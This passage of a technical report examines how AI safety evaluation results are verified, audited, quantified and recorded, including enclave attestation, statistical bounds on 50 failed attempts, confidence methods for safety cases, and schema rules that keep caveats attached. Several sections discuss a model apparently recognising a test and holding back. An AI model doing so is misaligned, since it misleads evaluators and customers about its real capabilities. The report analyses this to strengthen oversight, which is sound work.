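The last step would prevent the developer from using the preview model's result to vouch for the released model. For the first step, Trask and colleagues recommend building the enclave's software from public code in a way that lets anyone rebuild it and get the same hash. Otherwise the hash shows that the software hasn't changed, but not what it does.

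Schnabl and colleagues tested a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on three benchmarks, with 500 prompts each. Their enclave could not use a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. Their table lists a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in the enclave and $0.12 on a GPU, so the enclave cost about 48 times as much. They report 21.7 times, which seems too low and matches the ratio for an ordinary processor with no enclave. The enclave was also about 110 times slower than the GPU.

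The researchers had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave's memory. The compressed model scored 51.4 per cent on the MMLU exam, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9 per cent on a GPU, though some other settings also differed. A signed statement can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that they behave alike. Compression could make a model fail more often on the prohibited task and therefore look safer than the one people use.

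Newer chips have largely removed the problem of computing overhead. A pilot in 2024 used only GPT-2, a tiny model by today's standards, and five rows of test data. Trask and colleagues have since tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave that included an NVIDIA H100 GPU, using private question sets from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, and Singapore's AI safety institute. They put the overhead below 5 per cent, but this figure comes from an NVIDIA article, not their own test. *EnclaveX* (2026) also reports negligible overhead for language models on a newer NVIDIA chip.

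Everyone involved still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, because a leaked key would let someone forge the signatures. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud provider and the manufacturer would have to collude to defeat the system. In their pilot, Google owned the model and provided the cloud, so it had more to gain from seeing the questions than an unrelated provider would.

Another drawback is that both designs release only aggregate results, to protect the questions and the model. For the 50 attempts, this means the two transcripts in which the model seemed to notice the test would be lost when the enclave shut down, unless the auditor had written code to look for such signs. The developer could then prove that the score was genuine, but nobody could inspect the runs behind it.

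#### Proof without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to prove a statement without revealing the secret behind it. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the auditor receives the model's design, the test material, a claimed value and a commitment to the weights, which works much like a hash. The proof shows that the committed weights produce the claimed value, and the auditor learns nothing else about them. Nobody has to trust a chip manufacturer. However, the test material is a public input, so this version would not suit an auditor who wants to hide the questions from the developer.

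The amount of computation required is the larger obstacle. Schnabl and colleagues describe an earlier system of this kind as orders of magnitude slower than theirs. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) produced proofs for DeepSeek-V3, a very large model, but described the process as computationally intensive and predicted that a GPU version would be several orders of magnitude faster.

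Whichever method the developer used, the proof would cover only one model and one test. If the test allowed only a calculator, even excellent proof would not show what the model does with other tools.

### Tying each claim to admissible evidence

Provenance can also cover the argument built on a test. Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, proposes a system in which a language model drafts an argument and an ordinary program decides whether to admit it to the official record. The draft is a graph of claims, rules, evidence, assumptions, reasoning steps and uncertainties. The program applies five checks:

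1. Every claim has at least one piece of evidence, or a label marking it as an assumption that a person must approve.
2. All the evidence comes from an authorised type of source.
3. The argument includes every step that the rules require.
4. No claims directly conflict, unless the graph shows the conflict openly.
5. Every part written by AI has a PROV record of the model version, the prompt version, the documents retrieved and any human edits.

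If a draft fails, the system reports the reason, and the model or a person tries again. An auditor can later find out which model drafted a claim and who approved it.

The first check is weak because a program can establish that a claim links to an authorised document, but not that the document supports it. The claim "The released model cannot do the prohibited task" would pass with a link to the report on 50 attempts. Moghaddam says that the system keeps unsupported claims out of the record, which is true only if "unsupported" means "without a link". Repeated attempts to pass the check could make things worse, because the model may attach whichever authorised document is closest.

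The second half of that check is more promising. If the engineer had to label "the released model is no better at the task than the tested version" as an assumption, a named person would have to approve it. Moghaddam offers design arguments and worked examples, so nobody yet knows whether reviewers would examine such assumptions before approving them.

### What an auditor could see

A signature identifies an auditor but does not show how much the auditor was allowed to examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit deserves.

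| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and attention to risks across the company | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
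| AAL-4 | Enough scrutiny to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the level, auditors might inspect a model's internals, training records and the company's use of computing power, and interview staff. They should also be able to choose their own measures, instead of confirming results on tests the company picked. An auditor with that freedom could have asked for the prohibited task to be run again with internet access.

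To prevent reliance on verdicts after their conditions have changed, the proposal would have audit findings list their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer held. Somebody would still have to write the assumptions in a form that software could monitor. It is easy to monitor whether a model has internet access, but hard to monitor whether anyone has found a better way to prompt it.

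An assurance level describes the audit, not the model. A thorough audit might conclude that a model is dangerous, so a gate that releases any model with "AAL-2" in its record could release a dangerous one. Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could benefit from more auditing, though they also call for tighter control of auditors.

### Checking a "third party" label

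In formats such as *Every Eval Ever*, a record's producer states whether the evaluator was independent. A developer has an obvious reason to choose "third party", and validation cannot establish whether the label is accurate. Honest producers may also disagree about what the label means. In the test of Gemini, outside organisations supplied the questions, Google supplied the model and the cloud service, and half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. "Collaborative" seems the fairest description, but someone who considered only who owned the questions might well enter "third party".

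SLSA addresses a similar problem by having each consumer keep a list of the organisations it recognises and the highest level it will accept from each. In SLSA's example, one organisation claims Level 3, but the consumer trusts it only up to Level 2. A safety gate could likewise ignore the producer's label, check who signed the result, and count the result as independent only if the signer is on the consumer's own list.

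Maintaining the list takes expertise that a small customer may not have. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation scheme for auditors, overseen by an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. A gate could check the scheme's register, but accreditation alone would not show that an auditor was independent in a particular case. The auditors in the Delve dispute were also licensed, according to Delve.

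Independence also varies from job to job, because an organisation may audit one developer and work as a paid consultant to another. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry. They also propose standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Instead of the single label "third party", which an accreditation body cannot check against a contract, a record could state who paid for the test, who chose it and whether the developer could block publication. The producer could still lie, but the accreditation body could compare these answers with the contract.

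## How to record and combine uncertainty

A customer who has traced "prohibited task: pass" back to its test still has to decide how far to rely on it. The engineer's result leaves room for three kinds of doubt:

- Sampling error: the developer made only 50 attempts, and another 50 might have gone differently.
- Doubt about the test: the attempts may not measure the risk the customer faces, because the model had few tools and may have recognised the test.
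- Doubt about the argument: even a good test may not justify the conclusion that somebody draws from it.

Statistical methods deal mainly with sampling error. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Causal Analysis*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, explains that conventional statistics can estimate part of the uncertainty in a set of data. The overall uncertainty also includes doubt about whether the data apply.

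### What 50 failures can rule out

Suppose that the model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt and that the attempts are independent. The chance of 50 failures in a row is then (1 − p)⁵⁰. The upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

If the true success rate were above 5.8 per cent, the developer would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no successes in 50 attempts. Lower rates are much harder to exclude. A model with a 2 per cent success rate would have about a 36 per cent chance of failing all 50 attempts (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). If customers asked it to do the task 1,000 times, it would succeed about 20 times.

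The same 50 failures support different claims at different confidence levels:

| Claim about the success rate | Confidence level |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 99.5% |
| Below 5.8% | 95% |
| Below 2% | 64% |
| Below 1% | 39% |
| Below 0.1% | 5% |

A developer can therefore make a weak claim with high confidence or a strong claim with low confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes the same choice for safety cases. The strongest claim is that the model cannot do the task, and statistics alone cannot establish it, however many times the model fails.

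The 5.8 per cent figure is a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5 per cent chance of error on one side. The standard exact method for a two-sided interval gives an upper bound of 7.1 per cent. Both are correct, but a record that holds only two bounds and a confidence level does not show which method the producer used.

Whether the attempts are independent matters more. Suppose the engineer used ten prompts five times each, and the model always responds to a given prompt in the same way. The developer then has only ten independent attempts, and the upper bound rises to 26 per cent.

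#### Why the bound does not cover the other doubts

In the formula, *p* is the success rate of one version of the model, with one set of tools, in one test. A model that succeeds 40 per cent of the time with a web browser and never without one would fail all 50 attempts in a test without a browser. A model that could not do the task at all would also fail all 50, so the result cannot distinguish between the two.

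Test recognition causes a similar problem. Discarding the two suspicious transcripts would raise the bound only slightly, from 5.8 to 6.1 per cent, but the model may have noticed the test in the other 48 too. If it always recognised the test and held back, it would also fail 5,000 times out of 5,000. The bound would then fall to 0.06 per cent, although the developer would have no better evidence about ordinary use.

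Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula for the effect of a mistaken argument:

overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

Here *P* is the probability that the argument is right. Imagine a customer who is 90 per cent sure that the test is a fair guide to the released model. The customer takes 5.8 per cent as a pessimistic success rate if so, and guesses 50 per cent if not:

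0.9 × 0.058 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.10

With 5,000 failures instead of 50, the answer would be about 5 per cent, and it would stay there however many more were added, because the remaining risk comes entirely from the chance that the argument is wrong. If the customer raised *P* to 99 per cent, perhaps by asking for a test with internet access that the model also failed, 5,000 failures would lower the answer to about 0.6 per cent. The customer's guesses are invented, but the pattern holds for similar numbers.

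### What uncertainty fields hold

The "uncertainty" block of *Every Eval Ever* has fields only for sampling error, and producers often leave them empty. Zhao suggests storing an interval as the value of an assertion, but this would also record only sampling error.

CycloneDX's confidence score is broader because an assessor can lower it for any doubt. But a reader who sees only 0.5 cannot tell which doubt lowered the score. Running more of the same attempts would help if the assessor thought 50 were too few, but not if the assessor was worried about the missing browser.

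Even sampling error depends on what a claim covers. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a statistical guide called AI 800-3, warns that common methods of analysis can confuse different notions of performance. A model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark is a different quantity from its accuracy on similar questions, and the interval for the second is usually wider because it has to allow for the choice of questions. Fifty attempts with one prompt might support a claim about that prompt, but they would provide little evidence about other ways of asking for the prohibited task.

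CAISI tested a method for estimating the second kind of accuracy, using 22 language models and three popular benchmarks. The method also estimates how difficult each question is and how much each source contributes to the variation in scores. The method is useful, but the similar questions would still come from the same kind of test.

### What NIST's draft asks evaluators to report

In January 2026 CAISI published a draft of AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to automated benchmark tests of language models and AI agents. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST invited comments until 31 March.

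The draft goes well beyond error bars. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, reports that it asks evaluators to:

- state how they will use the measurements and what ability they want to measure
- document what the benchmark actually measures, and whether it matches that aim or is only a proxy
- report confidence intervals or standard errors
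- qualify their claims and avoid stretching results beyond the test's intended scope.

An engineer who followed this advice would report the 5.8 per cent bound and explain that a test without internet access is only a proxy for the released product. That would be much better than reporting only "pass". But Smith puts a number only on sampling error, so the doubts about tools and test recognition would go into prose, which a simple gate cannot use.

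The draft also treats internet access as an important choice, mainly because a model could look up the answers and score higher than it should. On the prohibited task, the danger is instead that withholding access could make the model look safer than it is.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) argues that the draft, which has a practice called "Report Qualified Claims", should also consider non-technical people who rely on the results, for example for credentials, regulation or insurance. The objection is fair, because an insurer may see only a claim that somebody else has shortened. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on research into the reliability of AI agents to argue that accuracy alone is not enough.

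In July, an international network on AI evaluation published its own guidance, which refers readers to AI 800-2 for tests of agents but does not cover how to interpret results (NAAIMES, 2026).

### How combining evidence can mislead

Safety claims usually rest on several pieces of evidence. Suppose two tests each have a 10 per cent chance of failing to support a claim, and either alone would be enough to support it. If the tests are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If the second test is a copy of the first, the chance is still 10 per cent.

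Real evidence often falls between these extremes. For example, an outside tester might repeat the prohibited task with the developer's prompts, and half of each test's 10 per cent chance of error might come from the model recognising those prompts. The chance that both tests are wrong would then be about 5 per cent. A provenance record would correctly show two runs by two organisations, but a program that treated the runs as independent would put that chance at only 1 per cent.

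Copies can also inflate sample sizes. If a program counted the engineer's result four times, as 200 failures, the upper bound would fall from 5.8 to 1.5 per cent, although nobody had run another test.

Matters are different when a claim needs every step of an argument to hold. Five necessary steps, each independently 95 per cent likely to hold, give

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

so a chain of steps that each look reliable has nearly a one in four chance of containing a failure. Here a shared cause can help, because the steps may then fail together instead of separately. The combined figure could be as high as 95 per cent if they always fail together, or as low as 75 per cent if they never do.

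The right calculation therefore depends on how the pieces fit together. Bloomfield and Rushby take three supporting claims with confidences of 90, 85 and 80 per cent and calculate confidence in the main claim in several ways:

| How the three supporting claims relate | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|
| All are necessary, and their dependence is unknown | At least 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | 61% |
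| Each covers a separate, equal share of the risk | 85% |
| The weaker two address only doubts that the strongest already removes | 90% |
| Each independently addresses the whole claim | 99.7% |

A developer who wanted a high number could choose the last row. If a record stores three confidence scores but not the relationship between them, whoever writes the software makes that choice.

### Subjective logic and the missing evidence behind 0.5

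A probability of 0.5 could describe a coin that somebody has tossed 100 times or a strange object that nobody has tossed at all. Subjective logic, developed by the computer scientist Audun Jøsang, separates these cases by giving an opinion about a claim four parts:

- Belief is the weight of evidence for the claim.
- Disbelief is the weight of evidence against it.
- Uncertainty is the weight that the evidence leaves unassigned.
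- The base rate is the probability someone would give the claim before seeing any evidence.

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1, so an increase in one reduces the total left for the other two. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) shows them as the axes of a triangle.

A common way to turn observations into an opinion uses *r* for the number in favour and *s* for the number against:

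```
belief       = r / (r + s + 2)
disbelief    = s / (r + s + 2)
uncertainty  = 2 / (r + s + 2)

projected probability = belief + base rate × uncertainty
```

With a base rate of 0.5, opinions on whether the model will succeed on its next attempt would look like this:

| Observations | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50 successes and 50 failures | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
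| No successes and 50 failures | 0 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The first two rows call for different actions. A customer with no observations should ask for a test, while a customer with 50 successes already knows that the model often does the prohibited task. A gate that receives only the projected probability cannot distinguish these cases.

The uncertainty of 0.04 in the last row reflects only the number of attempts. A customer who doubts the test can discount it by multiplying belief and disbelief by a factor such as one half and adding the remainder to uncertainty. With that factor, disbelief is 0.48, uncertainty is 0.52, and the projected probability rises from 0.02 to 0.26. With a base rate of 0.1 instead of 0.5, it would be 0.05. When uncertainty is this high, the result depends heavily on the base rate the customer assumed, so a record should include the base rate and the discount as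 well as the result.

### Tests of confidence calculations

Safety engineers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in a whole argument from confidence in its parts. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve of them for NASA. Five use Bayesian networks, which model how probabilities depend on one another. Six use Dempster–Shafer theory, which can leave some belief unassigned, or a related method such as Jøsang's triangle. One uses weighted averages.

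Graydon and Holloway reproduced the published examples where they could, then altered them to see whether the results stayed plausible. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve methods. They could not test the other three this way, because the papers on those methods contained no worked example they could reproduce and suitably alter.

One counterexample concerns a system with 21 hazards. With good evidence about all of them, a method based on Dempster–Shafer theory gave the safety claim a sufficiency of 0.801 out of 1. When Graydon and Holloway made the evidence about one hazard very bad, the figure fell only to 0.765, because the good evidence about the other hazards masked the problem. Six of the methods could mask missing or contrary evidence in this way. A developer could similarly use 20 good results on harmless tasks to conceal a terrible result on the prohibited one.

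Describing 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard lowered the score from 0.765 to 0.079, even though neither the system nor the evidence had changed. An author could therefore raise the score just by dividing the well-supported hazards more finely.

In another method, confidence that a system was safe depended partly on confidence that the engineers had found all its hazards. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the hazard list from 85 to 0.1 per cent, confidence in safety fell only from 89 to 86 per cent. Someone who thinks the list is almost certainly incomplete should not be 86 per cent sure that the system is safe.

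They also looked for evidence that the methods worked and found little. One team had run an experiment with 31 master's students. Another had given a presentation to 21 safety experts, after which 13 agreed that its method would lead to more accurate assessments and eight were neutral.

Graydon and Holloway acknowledge that a few counterexamples do not prove that a method is worse on average than unaided judgement. They reasonably put the burden of proof on the method's proponents, since its results could help justify deploying a dangerous system.

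#### The reply from Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this criticism of other methods but defend calculating confidence as a supplement to other checks. In Assurance 2.0, assessors first look for defeaters and check that the argument is logically sound. They calculate confidence only if the argument passes. Assessors would have stopped at the very bad evidence about one of 21 hazards before good evidence could mask it.

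The new method also multiplies confidence by the probability that an argument's conditions hold. For the hazard-list example, it gives much more sensible answers of 76.5 per cent when confidence in the list is 85 per cent, and less than 0.1 per cent when it is 0.1 per cent.

Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing about dividing hazards. Two claims with confidences of 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5 per cent. If an author splits the first into ten claims at 95 per cent each, the average rises to 90.9 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, because part of a test campaign deserves less confidence than the whole. That is true of an honest split, but the assessor still has to notice the split and lower the figures, because averaging doesn't correct for it.

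The new method can also produce odd results. In one example, testing gives 95 per cent confidence in a claim and a separate analysis gives 90 per cent. If the two are independent, together they give 99.5 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by a 90 per cent chance that the two are adequate and independent, which leaves 89.5 per cent. The developer would have got a higher figure by submitting the testing alone. If the only worry is that the two overlap, the combined figure should never fall below 95 per cent.

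Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend two of their own earlier methods for general use, because the results were almost always very low and depended little on the structure of the argument. They support the replacement with derivations and worked examples, but not with a trial showing that ordinary assessors get trustworthy results, which is the evidence Graydon and Holloway wanted most.

### Confidence in a frontier AI safety case

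Barrett and colleagues applied those two earlier methods to part of a published safety case about cyberattacks. The argument was that if an AI system enabled a new kind of attack, the developer would detect it and take the system offline within seven days. This required three steps, and Barrett and colleagues assigned illustrative confidences to the evidence and conditions for each:

| Step | Evidence | Conditions | Product |
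|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Update the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Take the system offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

A further condition, with a confidence of 0.8, connects the three steps to the overall claim. The first method multiplies everything:

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17

The other adds up the doubts. These total 1.5, so confidence falls to zero.

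The 17 per cent figure is not an estimate for any real system, because the inputs are illustrative. The reverse calculation is more informative, as it shows that a developer would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in each of the seven parts to be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion. These parts are only a fragment of a full safety case. That much confidence seems very hard to justify for the claim that a company will detect every new kind of cyberattack within a day.

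Bloomfield and Rushby later reworked the example and got about 22 per cent, because they left out the further condition. They concluded that multiplication was exactly right here, since each step depends on the ones before it. Their newer approach therefore does not solve the problem with this argument.

Multiplication also lowers the total with every extra claim that carries any doubt, so a more thorough and candid safety case tends to score worse. The engineer could raise the number by leaving out the assumption that the released model is no better at the task than the tested version. Barrett and colleagues suggest that other argument structures, such as several different lines of evidence for one claim, might help.

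They also tried using language models as a panel of experts to estimate how likely various doubts were to prove justified, and ran the process ten times. They value this approach mainly because it is reproducible and transparent. But reproducible estimates can still be wrong. Graydon and Holloway point out that a method that always produced "medium confidence" would be perfectly repeatable.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that these numbers are more useful for comparing arguments and exploring "what if" questions than for deciding whether a system is safe. A gate that releases a model whenever its confidence exceeds 0.95 would use the numbers to make that decision, which they advise against.

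### A number, a word or a list of doubts

Designers of a safety record can store confidence in at least three forms:

| Form | The 50 attempts | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric field | Confidence: 0.5 | Software can compare and combine it | Readers cannot see which doubts it includes |
| Verbal scale | Confidence: medium | Assessors can use it without inventing a precise figure | People interpret the words differently |
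| List of open doubts | No internet access; earlier version; possible test recognition | Readers can see what to investigate | Software cannot easily weigh the items |

Numbers work best for sampling error, where the calculation is clear. For other doubts, they can give a judgement more authority than it deserves. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the space shuttle Challenger. Before it was lost, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about how rubber seals would behave in the cold. Wording also affects how people react to a number. Barrett and colleagues advise stating a 10 per cent chance of harm rather than saying "90 per cent safe", which may encourage people to take the risk.

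Verbal ratings avoid false precision, but they can hide disagreement. Bloomfield and Rushby report that officials understood "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion, and that this contributed to a major strategic failure. The same person's ratings can also vary. In the experiment with master's students, who used a five-point verbal scale, repeated assessments by the same student typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 of a category. If a gate accepts "high" and rejects "medium", its result could easily change when the same assessor rates the same argument again.

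A list is the most useful of the three for recording doubts about the test and the argument. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) treats confidence as the absence of doubt, so confidence grows as people eliminate reasons for doubt. People can do more with a list than with a score of 0.5. A developer could remove "no internet access" from the list by running the right test, and a customer who doesn't need internet access could ignore that item.

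Long lists need some indication of importance. Bloomfield and Rushby separate doubts that are serious individually from minor ones that matter only in large numbers, such as warnings from software that checks code. Ten of those might be acceptable and 100 might not. Barrett and colleagues propose a score for deciding which doubts to investigate first:

(probability that the doubt is justified + effect on confidence of refuting it) / effort to investigate it

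In an example from Barrett and colleagues, one doubt scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 ≈ 1.38 and another scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85. The probabilities are so much larger than the effects that a likely but trivial doubt could easily outrank an unlikely but devastating one. They allow teams to change the weights and advise them to check how much the ranking depends on the weights.

A short list of doubts, like a short list of defeaters, may mean only that nobody looked hard, so Barrett and colleagues also want outsiders to search for doubts. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental missile launch. Someone involved said the reviewers found it partly because they were not strongly inclined to confirm that the system was safe.

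## Rules that keep a caveat attached to its claim

A list of doubts is useful only if it reaches the consumer's software and the software acts on it. Web security and healthcare have long faced the same problem, because a program that overlooks a limit on a security certificate or a prescription can do harm. Designers of AI safety records could copy several rules from these fields. Below, "reader" means the software a consumer uses to process a record.

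### Refuse what the reader cannot understand

Most formats let software skip fields it doesn't recognise. Designers can then add fields without breaking old software, but old gates will skip any caveats in those new fields. This would happen with SLSA's verification summaries.

Web browsers use X.509 certificates to check a site's identity. The issuer can add extensions to a certificate and mark each one as critical. IETF's *RFC 5280 PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (2008), an internet standard for these certificates, requires software to reject a certificate if it contains a critical extension that the software doesn't recognise or can't process. The software may ignore an unfamiliar extension that isn't critical.

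FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records, similarly reserves the name "modifierExtension" for added fields that qualify or reverse the meaning of the data around them. HL7, which publishes FHIR, gives the example in *Extensibility* of an "anti-prescription", an instruction not to take a drug for a certain period. The example assumes that FHIR's medication request has no field for this, which was true of older versions, so a hospital that needs one has to add it. A program that skipped the added field would treat the request as an ordinary prescription, so the hospital puts the instruction under "modifierExtension".

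A program that can't interpret a modifier can reject the record, display the human-readable text without processing the data, ask a person to check, or attach a warning to anything it produces. A warning would suit a language model that summarises the 50 attempts for a manager, while a gate should reject the record or ask a person to check.

Converters have to check for modifiers, but programs that only move whole records don't. HL7's *FHIR to OMOP FHIR IG*, a guide to converting health records into a format for research databases, warns that a converter that discards every extension will silently bypass any modifiers. HL7 used to advise software to ignore ordinary extensions it did not recognise, but *Remove recommendation to ignore unknown extensions* changed the advice to preserving them where possible.

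A "must_understand" flag works only if the software reading the claim already checks for it. An existing gate that searches for "pass" would skip the new field, as it skips any field it doesn't recognize. A safety format therefore needs to require the check from its first version, or rename its result so that old gates don't find a "pass".

### Give a reason for every gap

FHIR also has standard codes for missing data. They distinguish a test that nobody performed from a value that nobody knows, a question that does not apply, and information that somebody has withheld. A safety record could use the same distinctions:

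| Reason for the gap | Example | What a gate should do |
|---|---|---|
| Not tested | Nobody gave the released model the task | Ask for a test |
| Unknown | A website copied the score without the number of attempts | Ask the developer |
| Not applicable | The model does not let testers choose a temperature | Continue |
| Withheld | The developer keeps the prompts secret | Ask for an auditor's verdict |

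In FHIR, an observation can have a value or a reason for its absence, but not both. This rule would have kept the −1 for an unknown risk level out of the average, because a program can't average the words "not tested".

"Not applicable" needs the most care, because it is the only reason in the table that lets a gate continue, and a producer in a hurry may choose it just to get past the gate. The schema can limit which fields accept it. For example, it can allow "not applicable" for temperature but not for the number of attempts, since every test has one.

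### Require qualifiers for good news

JSON Schema, a common language for describing JSON records, can make some fields compulsory only when another field has a certain value. This rule would apply to the prohibited task:

```json
{
  "required": ["result"],
  "if": {
    "properties": {
      "result": { "const": "no_success_observed" }
    }
  },
  "then": {
    "required": ["attempts", "upper_bound", "applies_to", "valid_until"]
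  }
}
```

A producer who reports no successes must supply the number of attempts, the statistical bound, the scope and the expiry date. These are optional for a producer who reports two successes, because two successes show that the model can do the task whether it made 50 attempts or 5,000.

FHIR has working rules of this kind. For example, if a record uses the extension for a house number, the address line must be filled in too. But HL7 points out that an extension's own rule cannot require the extension to be present, because the rule runs only when the extension is present. In a safety format, the favourable result should therefore carry the rule that requires the caveat, since a rule stored with the caveat would disappear along with it.

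Tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can now describe their inputs and outputs in the full 2020-12 version of JSON Schema, according to AI Alliance. A tool that returns safety results could therefore already adopt a rule that keeps each caveat attached to its claim.

Conditional rules check that a field is present, so an empty string will pass unless the schema also sets a minimum length. Validators written before JSON Schema had an "if" keyword will usually ignore the whole rule. Standard JSON Schema also can't compare a date with today's date, or the tested version with the one a customer plans to use, so the reader has to make those comparisons itself.

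### Fix the scope and the expiry date

An X.509 certificate has an expiry date, and it can also limit what its key can be used for. If the "key usage" extension is present and doesn't allow the key to verify other certificates, a reader must not use the key that way, even if the certificate is genuine.

A safety claim could list the model's hash, the tools, the system prompt and any safeguards in the same way. The reader would compare each item with the planned deployment and treat the claim as missing if any item didn't match. This would stop a customer's gate from applying the preview model's result to the released model.

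Expiry is harder, because nobody knows when a safety result will go out of date. MCP servers can already state how long a client may reuse certain results. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap includes planned support for ETags, which are labels that change when the content changes. A safety record needs both a time limit and a change label, since a result can go out of date whether or not the model changes.

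Developers will be tempted to renew a claim by changing its date. A record should therefore include the date of the test, and a claim should expire when the oldest evidence it depends on expires.

### Carry caveats forward when records merge

The most relevant proposal for AI agents is SEP-1913, a draft addition to MCP by authors at GitHub and OpenAI. MCP's four existing annotations describe what a tool does, and SEP-1913 would also label the data that the tool returns. One of its authors, writing as SamMorrowDrums (2025) in *SEP-1862*, lists labels for sensitive data, private data, content from outside systems, signs of malicious activity, and attribution.

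*MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026) describes how the labels would combine. Sensitivity could rise during a session but never fall. A yes-or-no label would be true of the whole if it was true of any part, and attributions would accumulate. If an agent combined a public web page with a private email, its notes would count as private and would name both sources.

The "any part" rule suits warnings, but it would be dangerous for reassurances. Suppose an agent merges the developer's test with an outsider's, and the outsider's record has the label "independent: true". Under that rule the merged record would also say "independent: true", and the developer's test would have gained an independence it never had. Safety records need different rules for different fields:

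| Field | Rule for the merged record |
|---|---|
| Warning, such as "the model seemed to notice the test" | True if true of any part |
| Reassurance, such as "the tester was independent" | True only if true of every part |
| Expiry date | The earliest date among the necessary parts |
| Test runs | List them all, and count each run once |

Warnings can also accumulate until every record has all of them. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, by Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, describes a method that passes on only the labels of inputs that influenced a model's output. A summary that didn't use the prohibited-task result would therefore not inherit its caveats. The method identified exactly the right labels in at least 75 per cent of cases.

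Removing a caveat should require more than editing a label. *Agenra* (2026) describes a language for controlling what AI agents may do with data. In this language, a tool can make a public version of a confidential report using code, supplied by the application, that selects approved fields. The original stays confidential because changing its label would not remove the secrets. Likewise, an agent should remove "no internet access" from a claim only after somebody has run the test with internet access.

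SEP-1913 is still some way from adoption. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* listed it as a draft in April 2026 and left open whether tool responses should have annotations. The proposal was not among those marked accepted or final in Model Context Protocol's index in late November. The next version of the specification is due on 30 March 2027. The rule about sensitivity may also need rewording, because Model Context Protocol (2026) removed protocol-level sessions in July. The application running the agent would have to decide where a session begins and ends.

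*Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) proposes that when one agent hands work to another, it attach a record with a field called "unresolved". This field would list doubts, such as a component version that nobody had checked. The second agent would inherit the record along with the work. How to combine such records across more than two agents is still an open question.

### The 50 attempts rewritten

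Under these rules, the engineer's record might look like this. The format is invented.

```json
{
  "task": "prohibited task",
  "result": "no_success_observed",
  "attempts": 50,
  "upper_bound": { "value": 0.058, "confidence_level": 0.95, "sides": 1 },
  "applies_to": {
    "model": "example/model-preview",
    "model_hash": "4f1c...",
    "internet_access": false,
    "code_execution": false
  },
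  "tester": { "chosen_by": "Example Developer", "paid_by": "Example Developer" },
  "test_awareness": { "suspicious_transcripts": 2 },
  "released_model_result": { "absent_because": "not_tested" },
  "outside_repeat": { "absent_because": "not_tested", "as_of": "2026-12-01" },
  "test_date": "2026-11-20",
  "valid_until": "2027-03-31",
  "must_understand": ["applies_to", "test_awareness", "valid_until"]
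}
```

All five caveats now have their own fields. The word "pass" is gone, so an old gate that searches for it will find nothing. The "as_of" date keeps the statement "no outside party has repeated the test" from becoming false when somebody later repeats it.

Suppose a customer wants to use the released model in a support service with internet access, starting in January 2027. The customer's policy accepts an upper bound of 1 per cent. A lenient reader and a strict one process the record as follows:

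| Field | Lenient reader | Strict reader |
|---|---|---|
| Result | No successes, so it approves | Continues |
| Must-understand list | Ignores it | Recognises all three fields |
| Expiry date | Ignores it | Still valid |
| Model hash | Ignores it | Objects: the service uses another version |
| Internet access | Ignores it | Objects: the service has it |
| Upper bound | Ignores it | Objects: 5.8 per cent is above 1 per cent |
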